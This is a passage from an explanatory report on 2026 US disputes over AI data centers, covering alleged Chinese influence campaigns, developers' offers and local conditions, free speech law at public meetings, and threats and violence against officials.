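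There is good evidence that Chinese accounts have tried to influence the debate. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity costs, then posted this material on X with links to real news stories. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, said that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the campaign had succeeded. His assessment is more credible because OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition.

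In August, X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that actors linked to China's Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" American opponents, which, if true, implies that those opponents already existed.

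The evidence about money is weaker. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss has given nearly $14 million to four groups that signed a letter calling for a moratorium. More than half went to the Indivisible Project, and $50,000 went to Greenpeace USA. These figures cover all his giving to each group, and all four groups work on many other issues, so the figures don't show how much of the money, if any, paid for campaigns against data centers. They also provide no evidence about China.

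A more direct link to China concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing organizations. WHMI, a Michigan radio station, covered a report accusing his network of opposing American AI infrastructure for nearly five years. One of the report's examples is an article by the antiwar group CodePink criticizing two Meta data centers. CodePink published the article openly, and publication alone doesn't show that it persuaded anybody. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) considers most of the evidence weak but concedes that fringe groups in such networks have helped block data centers in one or two places.

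O'Leary made the most specific accusation. He said his staff had examined IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet, and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for China against Stratos. He named the Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that helps Democratic candidates. An IP address can help show where a message came from, but not who paid for it.

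Both organizations denied the charge in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate said, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell." Elizabeth Hutchings of the Alliance said that O'Leary had claimed China was sending millions of dollars. NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. The documents don't rule out a payment in 2026, but O'Leary has offered no evidence of one and did not answer NPR's questions. The Alliance responded to the accusation with a video that showed a hammer and sickle and asked Utahns for donations.

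Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not found much evidence of foreign influence. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China had little need to make them when so many real people already opposed data centers. Even Sam Lyman, who wrote a Bitcoin Policy Institute report on Chinese influence that accusers often cite, acknowledged that "there is an organic opposition to data centers".

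Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which campaigns to protect Southern forests, told Engelfried that the speed of the boom had caught established organizations "kind of flat-footed" and left communities to start organizing on their own. The dates support this account. Food & Water Watch sent its first national letter about three weeks before the end of 2025, and by the end of that year Data Center Watch had counted 396 opposition groups.

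## The case for building, with and without conditions

Supporters of data centers are as mixed a group as the opponents. Technology companies want computing power, the Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China, building trades unions want work, and local officials want tax revenue. The companies and the administration make a national argument that would apply to a data center almost anywhere, while unions and local officials care more about what a particular project brings to its area. Many people would accept a data center on certain terms, and some of the most bitter disputes of 2026 were about those terms.

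### Demand for AI and competition with China

The companies' case starts with demand. Every question to an AI model uses computing power, training a new model uses much more, and the biggest companies are spending as if they expect both to keep growing. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, reported in May that big technology companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just agreed to buy computing power from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, probably because Anthropic didn't have enough of its own.

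Critics reply that strong demand for AI doesn't mean every proposed data center has a customer. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, complained in August about proposals in his state that had too little financing, no access to electricity and no agreement with a technology company to use the building, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to rein in new data center development*.

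The Trump administration adds an argument about national security. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits to beat China in AI, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan, from the same month, argued that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages. On this view, computing power limits both how good a country's models are and how widely it can use them, so if American towns keep refusing data centers, companies will build fewer of them or build them abroad, and China will catch up or pull ahead.

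This argument is stronger against a national moratorium than against a single town's refusal, because one rejected campus hardly changes the balance with China and the developer can usually try another county. Senator Sanders rejects the argument more fundamentally, because he doesn't think a handful of technology billionaires should make decisions about the future of humanity.

### Work, taxes and closed steel mills

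Many building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers, support data centers because a large one can employ thousands of people for years. Greg LeRoy, who founded a policy group critical of data centers, objects that this work is "not permanent labor". But every construction job ends, so an electrician might care more about whether another one follows. Some opponents want the work too, and the demands at the July 18 protests included well-paid union jobs.

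Brian O'Neill, a developer in the Philadelphia suburbs, wants to turn a closed steel mill in Plymouth Township into a data center. He has promoted the project partly by saying that 12,000 union workers would build it, according to Montco Today's *Conshohocken Residents Push Back on Proposed AI Data Center* (2025). A later study, which he commissioned, predicted 5,000 construction jobs a year for three years, 839 permanent jobs and $21.11 million a year in taxes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rowdy residents at Plymouth Township zoning meeting draw rebukes* (2026). The two construction figures may be compatible, since someone who works on the site for all three years counts three times in the study's total.

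The tax money appeals to officials in places where other revenue is falling. Plymouth has many empty offices, and council member Kristin Frederick Leonard said the township had refunded millions of dollars in property assessments. When discussing a plan to replace offices with townhouses, she said new tax income would mean "we won't have to raise taxes", according to *Plymouth Township’s planning agency votes 4-0 to not recommend data center*. O'Neill points to the same vacancies. Opponents doubt his numbers. In neighboring Upper Merion Township, he promised more than $55 million a year from a larger project. The township's tax collector, Evelyn Ankers, disputed the figures and said he had failed to pay taxes on his properties (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

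For a small, remote town, the case for building is about survival as much as tax rates. Don Flaherty is the mayor of Ellendale, North Dakota, which has 1,100 people and a very large data center under construction. In *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026), he says he saw a project of this kind, though not necessarily a data center, as "the answer for rural America". He also worries that the industry is a bubble that could burst and leave Ellendale behind.

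Building data centers on old industrial sites seems to avoid the fight over farmland. Mike Cenit, whose company owns the site of a former U.S. Steel plant, told Business Journal Daily that old power cables already run to the property. But steelworkers often lived close to the mill, and people still live in those neighborhoods. Frances Wood, who has asthma and lives about 400 feet from the Plymouth mill, fears emissions from the gas turbines that O'Neill wants to install.

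O'Neill compares his project to the mill's history and cites its founder as an example of a job creator. Hendrix (2026) interviewed researchers at the institute Data & Society for *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics*. The researchers found the same appeal to the industrial past across the state, and many communities that didn't believe it. The mill and a nearby tire company once employed thousands of people, so even 839 permanent jobs, O'Neill's own figure, would replace only some of the lost jobs.

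### Elias Wachtel's essay

In a June 2026 Atlantic essay, *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown*, Wachtel argues that most complaints exaggerate the drawbacks of data centers and overlook their benefits. He starts with jobs, citing research by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright that found local employment rose and stayed higher for years after construction. He also cites Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, who predicts that companies using AI for work such as medical research or self-driving vehicles will move close to data centers because the data will reach them slightly faster.

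Wachtel argues that the usual figures for data centers' water use are misleading. Some include water that evaporates behind hydroelectric dams, and many data centers reuse their cooling water. Data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters in 2023, while American golf courses used almost 2 trillion, about 30 times as much. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the country's water, but it does little to address the concerns of a farmer in southern New Mexico who shares a local supply with one very large project. Wachtel accepts that dry places should perhaps be cautious about water-cooled data centers.

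Wachtel is more cautious about electricity and says data centers use a "troubling share" of it. He argues that location matters, since some grids have power to spare and others are already strained, and that a state can keep prices down by adding supply, as Texas has done. He also cites Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers provide almost half of property tax revenue. He admits that Loudoun allowed noisy buildings too close to homes, and that a state can lose much of the gain by granting tax breaks.

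The essay ends with Wachtel's suspicion that many people oppose data centers because the buildings give physical form to a technology that frightens them. He thinks the practical problems are the same as those of any big industrial project and have familiar solutions, so the best question may be "where and how" to build.

Elizabeth Bauer in Maryland, who accepts data centers "in the right place", would agree with much of this. People who oppose AI itself would not, because they see a data center as the place where a company trains the models they fear, so to them it is much more than a symbol. Wachtel also says little about who should choose the site, and that choice is the subject of Humans First's main complaint.

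Some supporters are less patient with opponents. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) likens them to the activists who fought the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s and demanded a permanent halt to nuclear construction. The comparison fits people who want no data centers at all, but most groups campaigning for a national moratorium have asked for a pause.

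### Governors who want terms

Shapiro moved from promoting data centers to demanding terms within a few months. He praised the industry in his February budget address. On August 18, he signed an executive order that removed data centers from Pennsylvania's fast-track permit program, where they had made up more than half of approved projects (Malone, 2026, *Shapiro’s pivot*). He accused "predatory" developers of bullying towns but did not order a moratorium. His Republican opponent in the November election, Stacy Garrity, had called for a pause.

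The governor's standards for data centers include stricter rules on energy use, openness and community input. Keystone Newsroom reported that some residents and environmental groups consider the standards too weak, while industry groups expect them to hold back development. By late October, none of the projects formerly on the fast track had agreed to the standards.

Other politicians have focused on what a community should get in return. Maryland Governor Wes Moore's energy office told counties to write "wish lists" for developers. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for governor, proposed free electricity for towns that host a data center.

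Ars Technica's *Philly suburb* (2026) observes that developers often say they are willing to pay taxes, limit noise and hire locally until they see a specific list of requirements. Its example is Plymouth Township, which gave O'Neill 43 requirements.

### Plymouth Township's 43 demands

O'Neill's plan would put 2 million square feet of data center into ten existing buildings at the steel mill. He withdrew a first application in 2025 over a legal technicality and applied again in May 2026. Pennsylvania law doesn't let a township ban a lawful use of land, so Plymouth could not reject the plan outright, but it could set conditions to protect health and safety.

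On June 9, the township council announced it would oppose the application. It also said it might reconsider if O'Neill accepted a "binding and enforceable framework", according to *Plymouth Township’s council released a statement on data center application*. The 43 demands fill nine pages and cover noise, light and air pollution, water and power use, land use, taxes, and decommissioning (closing the data center at the end of its life and clearing the site).

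The council said that dropping its opposition would not commit it to supporting any plan, and a separate body, the zoning hearing board, decides on the application. Tom's Hardware's *Pennsylvania town lists 43 specific demands to approve new AI data center* overstates the council's position by presenting it as a promise to approve the project if O'Neill met every demand.

O'Neill rejected the list. In late July, he filed a legal challenge to the township's zoning ordinance, which he said made the project "too difficult" to build. According to WHYY's *Plymouth Township pushes back against proposed Conshohocken data center*, Lynne Viscio, who chairs the council, called the challenge an attempt to win approval "by throwing a tantrum". O'Neill said he had negotiated in good faith for months and had accepted "the majority" of the conditions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Montco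 data center fight, local officials say a developer has ‘bullied’* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because one unacceptable condition out of 43 is enough to stop a deal.

In explaining himself to the Inquirer, O'Neill talked about his rights as a landowner and didn't single out any demand. Plymouth's ordinance allows warehouses and laboratories in its heavy industrial zone, and it can also allow other uses "of the same general character", which O'Neill says include a data center. For the Generations (2026), an environmental group, replied in a joint legal comment that data centers do not fit any use on the township's list. O'Neill also argues that Pennsylvania towns must make room in their zoning for every legitimate use, and that if Plymouth won't work with him in good faith, he will get his data center "by right".

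The challenge gives O'Neill a reason to refuse even demands he could afford to meet. If he wins, he may be able to build without most of the 43 conditions, and if he loses, he can go back to negotiating. On the day the council accused him of bullying, he told a reporter he was "always willing to make a deal".

A lawyer for another Pennsylvania landowner made a clearer case against long lists of conditions. East Vincent Township had drafted rules on building height, buffers, lighting and tree-cutting. The lawyer said the conditions "appear reasonable and necessary on their face" but would together prevent the planned development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The township shelved the rules after its solicitor warned that they could lead to a legal challenge. A long list can work as a ban, but a hyperscale data center near homes can cause many separate problems, and a short list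 would leave some of them out.

O'Neill's experience in Upper Merion suggests concessions may not be enough either. He agreed to follow some of the strict rules the township had adopted after he applied, and promised to generate his own power and use scrubbers to control emissions, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. The supervisors unanimously rejected the plan in August, and O'Neill sued in September. *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (DuChene, 2026) reported that he withdrew a zoning appeal in October, but that his lawyer said the lawsuits would continue. The Plymouth proposal was still pending in early November.

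### What developers offered, and what binds them

As opposition grew, developers offered communities more, including gifts that had nothing to do with data centers. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Some offers backfired. A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, turned down $250,000 from Google, more than the department's annual budget, because of local concerns about the company's project. Steve Talburt, a county commissioner there, told Hoplamazian that Google was "just trying to throw money around".

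Informal donations are not always legally enforceable, according to Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University. Anti-bribery laws also make it hard for a local government to accept a benefit explicitly in exchange for approving a project. But officials can sign binding agreements on issues related to a project's possible harms, such as its water use or the extra work for the fire service. In the table below, the Saline Township terms come from Planet Detroit (2025), the Plymouth terms from the Inquirer, and the rest from Hoplamazian.

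| Promise | Place | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million for farmland, fire services and community projects; no water for cooling; a 55-decibel noise limit; a decommissioning fund | Saline Township, Michigan | Court order |
| Only clean energy, local hiring, yearly reports, $20 million for community development | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Formal agreement with the city |
| $10 million for a recreation center | City of Saline, Michigan | Donation |
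| $10,000 for every household | Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | Proposal that depends on approval |
| Closed-loop cooling and on-site power | Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania | None unless it becomes a condition of approval |

Saline Township's terms have the firmest basis, because a judge signed them as a consent order (Sheldon, *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*). But the township got them by settling a lawsuit over its refusal to allow the data center. The payments come to about 0.03% of the project's $43 billion cost.

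A township can also demand terms before it gives final approval. In February 2026, planners in Van Buren Township, Michigan, gave preliminary approval to a 1 GW data center, provided that the developer, Panattoni, signed a development agreement with the township board (Planet Detroit, 2026). *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) reports that a vote in October cleared the way for the project, which should open by late 2027.

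Developers also commonly offered to use cooling systems that need less water. In a closed-loop system, the same water circulates through sealed pipes, so the data center needs little new water once the system is full. Air cooling can use almost no water. However, saving water can mean using more electricity, according to a University of Michigan guide for local officials (2026). Such promises don't always win approval. In Allen Park, Michigan, the planning commission rejected a project even though its developer, Solstice Data, said the cooling system would not be connected to the city's water and the generators would meet the noise limit, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

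Some developers offered smaller buildings. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, Sentinel Data Centers proposed a reduced plan of 887,000 square feet. Its chief executive, Josh Rabina, told the township board that if approvals or appeals dragged on, the company would build the larger version it already had permission to build, according to the law firm High Swartz. One resident called the smaller plan "a poor attempt in acting like you care about our township". An approved plan limits what a developer may build, but the developer can ask to amend it. By July, the East Whiteland developer was proposing more changes, although some preliminary construction had started, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

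Even a small project can fail. The developer of a 17-acre "boutique" data center in North Coventry, Pennsylvania, began looking for another site after the project was rejected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Moving a project may satisfy the first town but can start the same argument in the next.

The industry has also spent millions of dollars to improve the image of data centers, according to a Grist article that Wachtel cites. O'Neill released his economic study days before the Plymouth hearing in August, but the audience there shouted down his lawyer and his expert witness. Companies have also tried to win trust with voluntary promises. Microsoft decided to stop using NDAs, and big technology companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to pay for the power their data centers need.

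Even a signed agreement is useful only if someone can check it. Water utilities and environmental advocates interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local governments, said there were no standard reports for comparing a data center's water use with what the developer had promised. Several interviewees knew of no data center that had been formally decommissioned, so most rules about who clears the site are untested. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute warned Hoplamazian that the promised benefits may stop if a developer goes bankrupt or sells the project.

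## Free speech and safety at public meetings

Officials who order people out of data center meetings usually say they are enforcing the same rules for everyone, and some cite threats against them as a reason for caution. Opponents say the rules are an excuse to silence them. One of them, Lux Claridge, the teacher who clapped in Emporia, says "I have a right to clap" in 404 Media's *Clapping Is a First Amendment Right*.

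A limit on public comment can look rigged to the audience even when the official who set it considers it neutral. On July 28, the county commissioners in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, were to hear from the developers of Project Jupiter. According to Searchlight New Mexico's *Fallout grows from rambunctious and physical Project Jupiter meeting*, the chair, Manny Sanchez, announced that only 30 people could comment, first come, first served, for two minutes each. Normally anyone could speak for three minutes. Close to 60 people had signed up, so the change cut the comment time from about three hours to one. Sanchez said he wanted to get to the rest of the agenda. But the developers had bused in construction workers to speak, and most of the comments came from supporters.

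When the comments ended, protesters went to the front of the room chanting "Let us speak", and a private security guard allegedly pushed one of them to the ground. Deputies arrested three people that day for disorderly conduct. County Sheriff Kim Stewart said the deputies had not removed everyone Sanchez wanted out, because "he's not the king". Stewart's office planned to refer the guard to prosecutors for a felony assault charge, though the guard's employer said he had acted appropriately.

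### What a council may restrict

Under the First Amendment, how much a government can restrict speech depends partly on where people are speaking. Courts generally treat a council meeting with a comment period as a "limited public forum", a place the government has opened for discussing particular business. Georgetown Law's *Protecting and Preserving the Public Meeting Space* (2024), a guide for local officials, explains that a council can confine speakers to the subject on the agenda but can't favor one opinion about it. At a data center hearing, for example, the chair may stop someone who talks about potholes, but stopping only the data center's opponents would be viewpoint discrimination, which is unconstitutional.

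A council can also regulate how people speak. The rules must apply regardless of the speaker's message, serve an important purpose such as an orderly meeting, and leave people other ways to make their point. Courts have upheld limits of three to five minutes per speaker, bans on signs, and requirements that speakers sign up in advance with their name and topic. Hobart's demand that Pablo Payan identify himself was therefore probably lawful, whether or not his arrest was.

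The limits in Doña Ana County were probably lawful too, at least as Sanchez announced them. To win, a challenger would need evidence that he chose them to keep opponents from speaking, or that he enforced them unevenly. Courts have also let councils restrict comments to local residents. Neeshia Macanowicz of the group Stop Project Jupiter complained that most speakers came from El Paso, Juárez and Albuquerque, while people from the communities around the site never got a turn. Giving residents the first 30 places would have saved just as much time.

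The details vary by region because each federal appeals court sets precedents for its own group of states. The Tenth Circuit includes Oklahoma, Kansas, New Mexico and Utah, where many of the best-known arrests took place. Its precedents leave some doubt about whether a council meeting is a limited public forum or a designated one, in which restrictions face a tougher test. In 1999, the court treated a county commission meeting as a designated forum, but neither side had disputed the label. In *Shero v. City of Grove* (2007), it said the question was unclear and left it open.

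Courts disagree about whether officials can ban insults at public meetings. Georgetown Law notes that the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, upheld a ban on "personal attacks." The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and Ohio, struck down a school board's ban on "abusive" and "antagonistic" statements as viewpoint discrimination. A rule that stops a resident from calling a council member corrupt over a data center deal might therefore be valid in Virginia but not in Michigan.

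### What counts as a disruption

In 2002, Robert Norse gave the city council of Santa Cruz, California, a silent Nazi salute to protest the mayor's treatment of another speaker. A council member objected, the mayor ordered Norse out, and police arrested him. Two years later, police arrested him at another meeting for whispering. When Norse sued, the city argued that it could treat any violation of its decorum rules as a disturbance.

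In *Norse v. City of Santa Cruz* (2010), a precedent for California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit rejected the city's argument that it could remove people for harmless conduct by calling it disruptive. "Actual disruption means actual disruption," the judges wrote. The city had also claimed that the audience had no First Amendment rights once the comment period was over. Its lawyer accepted that a council could then eject people who gave a thumbs-down and keep those who gave a thumbs-up. The court held that the whole meeting remains a limited public forum, so the audience still has First Amendment rights after the comment period.

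Alex Kozinski, then the court's chief judge, added in a separate opinion that the salute would have gone unnoticed if the council member hadn't interrupted the meeting to complain about it. In *Acosta v. City of Costa Mesa* (2013), the Ninth Circuit struck down an ordinance against "disorderly, insolent, or disruptive behavior" at council meetings because it wasn't limited to actual disturbances.

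A speaker can disrupt a meeting without being loud. In a 1990 case about the city of Norwalk, the Ninth Circuit said that talking too long, repeating the same point or wandering off the subject can disrupt a meeting because it keeps the council from getting through its business. Officials can interrupt such a speaker, switch off the microphone or have the person removed.

The Tenth Circuit may let officials restrict more speech. Staff at a public library in Lawrence, Kansas, told Justin Spiehs to put away the signs he was displaying, including a blank one, or leave. In *Spiehs v. Morgan* (2026), the court upheld the library's ban on signs because they "could disturb" people who were reading or studying, a lower bar than an actual disturbance. But the judges relied heavily on a library's purpose as a quiet place. A public hearing exists so that people can speak, so a city would find it harder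 to justify requiring silence there.

### Suing over an arrest

A person arrested at a meeting can use the First Amendment as a defense in the criminal case, but suing for damages afterwards is harder. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), someone who claims the police arrested them in retaliation for their speech must generally prove that the police lacked probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing the person had committed a crime. Offenses such as disorderly conduct are broad enough that the police can often show probable cause.

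Justice Samuel Alito defended this rule in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). He argued that without it, anyone arrested for trespassing or blocking traffic while carrying a sign could claim that the police had arrested them because of the sign. Courts would then have to investigate the officer's motives, which are easy to allege and hard to disprove.

An exception applies when a person has objective evidence that the police don't normally arrest people for the same conduct. Sylvia Gonzalez, a council member in a small Texas town, had helped organize a petition against the city manager. The police later arrested her for allegedly taking the petition from the mayor's papers. She searched ten years of local cases under the same law and found 215 felony indictments, none for anything similar. A lower court had required examples of specific people who did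 the same thing and were not arrested. The Supreme Court ruled that this requirement was too strict and that her search was a permissible kind of evidence, then sent the case back.

The other route applies when the retaliation is official city policy. Fane Lozman, a persistent critic of the council in Riviera Beach, Florida, sued the city over an alleged breach of open-meetings law. He says council members then met in closed session and planned to intimidate him. Five months later, during a comment period, he began talking about the arrests of officials elsewhere and refused to stop. A council member told an officer to "carry him out". In *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2018), the Supreme Court held that he could pursue his claim, even though he conceded that there was probable cause for his arrest, because he alleged an official policy of retaliation. He still had to prove that the policy existed,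 and the city could win by showing that it would have arrested him anyway.

These cases are slow. Norse sued two weeks after his first arrest and waited more than eight years for the ruling that let him go to trial. The Supreme Court revived Lozman's claim more than 11 years after his arrest. A town would normally approve or reject a data center much sooner than that.

### Clapping after a warning

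A ban on applause can be neutral if it applies to both sides. Courts have looked favorably on rules against yelling, whistling and stamping, and clapping is similar. The Emporia commissioners had warned the audience repeatedly, so Claridge can't easily claim that the rule was a surprise. The case would be very different if there were evidence that the commissioners had tolerated applause for the data center's supporters.

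It's less clear that five claps after a speaker had finished were an actual disruption. The commissioners could argue that noise adds up over a whole evening, and that applause for one side may discourage people on the other from speaking. Claridge could answer, much as Kozinski did about the salute, that the claps would have been over in seconds if nobody had stopped the meeting to deal with them. Kansas is in the Tenth Circuit, so *Norse* is not binding there, and the city could cite *Spiehs* to support a rule that prevents noise before it causes trouble.

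The closest precedent involves the Arizona Senate, where people in an overflow room applauded and booed during a 2011 hearing on immigration. According to the court in *Salvador Reza v. Russell Pearce*, an officer asked Reza, an activist, to quiet the audience and said he might have to detain people if the loud clapping continued. Reza refused. A senator later had him removed and barred from the building.

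In *Reza v. Pearce* (2015), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the restrictions were viewpoint neutral because they were meant to let hearings continue without interruption. But it found a complete ban after "a single act of disruption" unreasonable, Courthouse News reported. The officers who enforced the senator's ban were immune from the lawsuit.

An officer in Emporia would probably have a good defense as well, because Claridge refused to leave and invited the police to drag them out. In *Norse*, the court ruled for the arresting officer because Norse had spoken up when the council tried to eject him, so the officer could reasonably think he was disturbing the meeting. A court could therefore decide that the Emporia commission was wrong to order Claridge's removal and still dismiss a claim against the police.

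Ismael Arvizu's arrest in Imperial County would be a better test of the law on clapping, because *Norse* and *Acosta* bind federal courts in California. The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), a conservative opinion column, reports that Arvizu had applauded another resident who threatened to start a recall petition against the county supervisors. If so, the supervisors had a personal interest in stopping the applause. But the charges against Arvizu include resisting arrest, so a court would also have to consider what he did when the deputies approached him.

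After Claridge's arrest, Emporia's commission moved its meetings online and ended public comment "in the interest of public safety", Gault reported. It planned to bring comments back on September 2. Ending comments for everyone is easier to defend under the First Amendment than removing one opponent, because it doesn't favor either side. But it left residents with even less chance to speak.

### Speaking a few seconds too long

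The three-minute limit in Claremore was almost certainly valid. In *Shero*, also an Oklahoma case, the judges upheld a three-minute limit even though nobody else was waiting to speak. They noted that David Shero could still reach people through flyers and a local newspaper. The Tenth Circuit later upheld a five-minute limit for the same reasons. Darren Blanchard would therefore do better to challenge how the city enforced the limit than the limit itself.

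A speaker who runs 15 to 30 seconds over and refuses to stop can disrupt a meeting, since every other speaker could do the same. But switching off the microphone would have solved that problem in Claremore. And if applause had used up some of Blanchard's time, as he said, he was asking for the same three minutes as everyone else.

The trespassing charge may depend on the order of events. OK Energy Today reported that officials ordered the arrest when Blanchard tried to ask for more time. According to the column in The Blaze, he had already stopped speaking and was delivering a written copy of his remarks. In that account, the disruption had ended before the police handcuffed him. A trespassing charge also generally requires that the person refused an order to leave from someone with authority to give it.

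Blanchard had just accused the city manager of breaking the open records law when the manager cut him off. That looks suspicious, but the manager would presumably have timed a friendly speaker too. If Blanchard sued for retaliation, he could use the kind of evidence Gonzalez collected. Many councils record their meetings, so his lawyers might be able to list every speaker who ran 30 seconds over and check whether police arrested any of them.

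No court has set a number of seconds or claps at which a nuisance becomes a disruption. Judges are unlikely to set one, because a 30-second delay matters more when 60 people are waiting to speak than when nobody is.

### Lawsuits by opponents and against them

The Doña Ana County protesters were among the first to prepare a civil claim over their treatment at a data center meeting. Their lawyer, Israel Chávez, represents four people, including two whom deputies arrested on July 28. In early August, he said he would file notice of a claim against the county and its security company, alleging excessive force, wrongful arrest and violations of his clients' free speech rights. The excessive force claim may be the easiest to prove, because the sheriff criticized the guards for "putting their hands on people".

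Similar disputes on other subjects have also led to lawsuits, and one suggests that a suit can change a rule before a court decides whether to award damages. In Newton, Iowa, police twice arrested a man named Petersen for criticizing the police department during public comments. A judge ruled in his favor in the criminal case, and he then sued the city, the mayor and the police chief, according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm representing him. In Surprise, Arizona, police arrested a woman named Massie after she criticized a pay raise for the city attorney. The city repealed its rule against "complaints" about its officials at council meetings after the free speech group FIRE sued on her behalf.

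Some data center opponents have been sued. The city of Edgerton, Kansas, sued two residents, Kimberly Twente and Carrie Schmidt, and their nonprofit group over a petition for a public vote on a proposed data center. On September 3, a judge dismissed the case under a state law against suits meant to silence public participation, according to the Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026). The petition could then move forward.

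The First Amendment alone might not have protected them as quickly. In *Shero*, a city had sued a critic for a declaration that it could withhold certain records, and the Tenth Circuit held that such a suit would not deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center* (Stern, 2026) argues for a federal law against lawsuits intended to discourage speech. Its main example is a mother who had to defend herself in court after obtaining public records about a Google data center.

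### Threats and violence

Early on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city-county council, and left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his 8-year-old son were home but were not hurt, according to Angelo (2026), in *A councilmember backed a data center project*. The bullets hit a few steps from the table where the boy had played with Legos the day before. Five days earlier, a city commission had voted 6 to 2 to rezone land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data center. Gibson had no vote on the commission but had publicly supported its decision.

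When Moneywise covered the shooting, the FBI was investigating and police had arrested no one. The note suggests a motive, but without a suspect there is no way to know whether the shooter was connected to the residents and clergy who had spoken against the project.

Other officials have reported threats. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reports that Amy Drake, a county council member in Indiana, said someone "swatted" her family in December 2025 while she was at a data center meeting. Swatting means making a false emergency call that sends armed police to a person's home. In January, police arrested a resident of Troy, Illinois, over an alleged threat to shoot city officials or contractors involved in a data center proposal.

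After the April arrest in El Centro, California, prosecutors said they expected to charge the suspect with making criminal threats and with misdemeanor online harassment. The public broadcaster KPBS reported that the county's statement didn't quote him or name the developer he had allegedly threatened, so the public couldn't judge how serious the threats were. Neither the Troy case nor the El Centro case had led to a conviction at the time of these reports.

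The First Amendment doesn't protect genuine threats of violence, but it can be hard to tell whether angry political speech is a threat. Peggy Price, who chairs the Imperial County board, objected to a post that read "Price and Kelley are not going to survive this." It could be a threat to kill the two supervisors or a prediction that they would lose their seats, and Price acknowledged that some of the posts could be read in more than one way. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Counterman v. Colorado*, prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

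In Dixon, Illinois, a resident organized a protest outside the home of Tom Demmer, a former state representative who was promoting a 387-acre data center site. According to a column by Daniel Horowitz in The Blaze, police arrested the organizer 12 hours later, and he faces felony charges of intimidation and stalking. The police said his communications had made Demmer fear for his family's safety. Horowitz says the police produced no credible evidence that anyone planned violence. A protest at someone's home can be frightening without being a threat, and officials were bound to be more frightened after the Indianapolis shooting.

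Each side has accused the other of making things worse. After the shooting, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, blamed opponents for "increasingly heated and false language", Heatmap reported. Heatmap's writer disputed the word "false" but saw a "powder keg" forming online. In Imperial County, a spokesperson for the data center's developer had called the project's opponents a "Satanic Cult". Dennis Morita, the city manager of Imperial, which is suing over the project, asked residents at a town hall to dissuade anyone considering violence.

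Violence can also come from people whose main target is AI. Days after the Indianapolis shooting, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also tried to break into the company's headquarters, carrying kerosene and an anti-AI manifesto. The Soufan Center had warned in November 2025 that online threats to sabotage data centers could produce "a new violent strand of extremism", according to the Miami Herald. In May, it reported that people connected to AI and data center construction were becoming targets in real life.

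These incidents justify some security at public meetings, such as bag searches or officers at the door, but do much less to justify most of the arrests there. Claridge, Blanchard and Payan faced charges connected with the conduct of a meeting, none involving a threat. Arvizu is an exception because prosecutors also charged him with threatening a public official, though the column in The Blaze mentions only his applause.

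### Police monitoring of opponents

In December 2025, four months before the Indianapolis shooting, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in the Philadelphia Police Department sent a confidential bulletin about data centers to police agencies around the country. The center is a "fusion center", one of the offices set up after the September 11, 2001, attacks to share information among local, state and federal police. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and published its contents in The Intercept article *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

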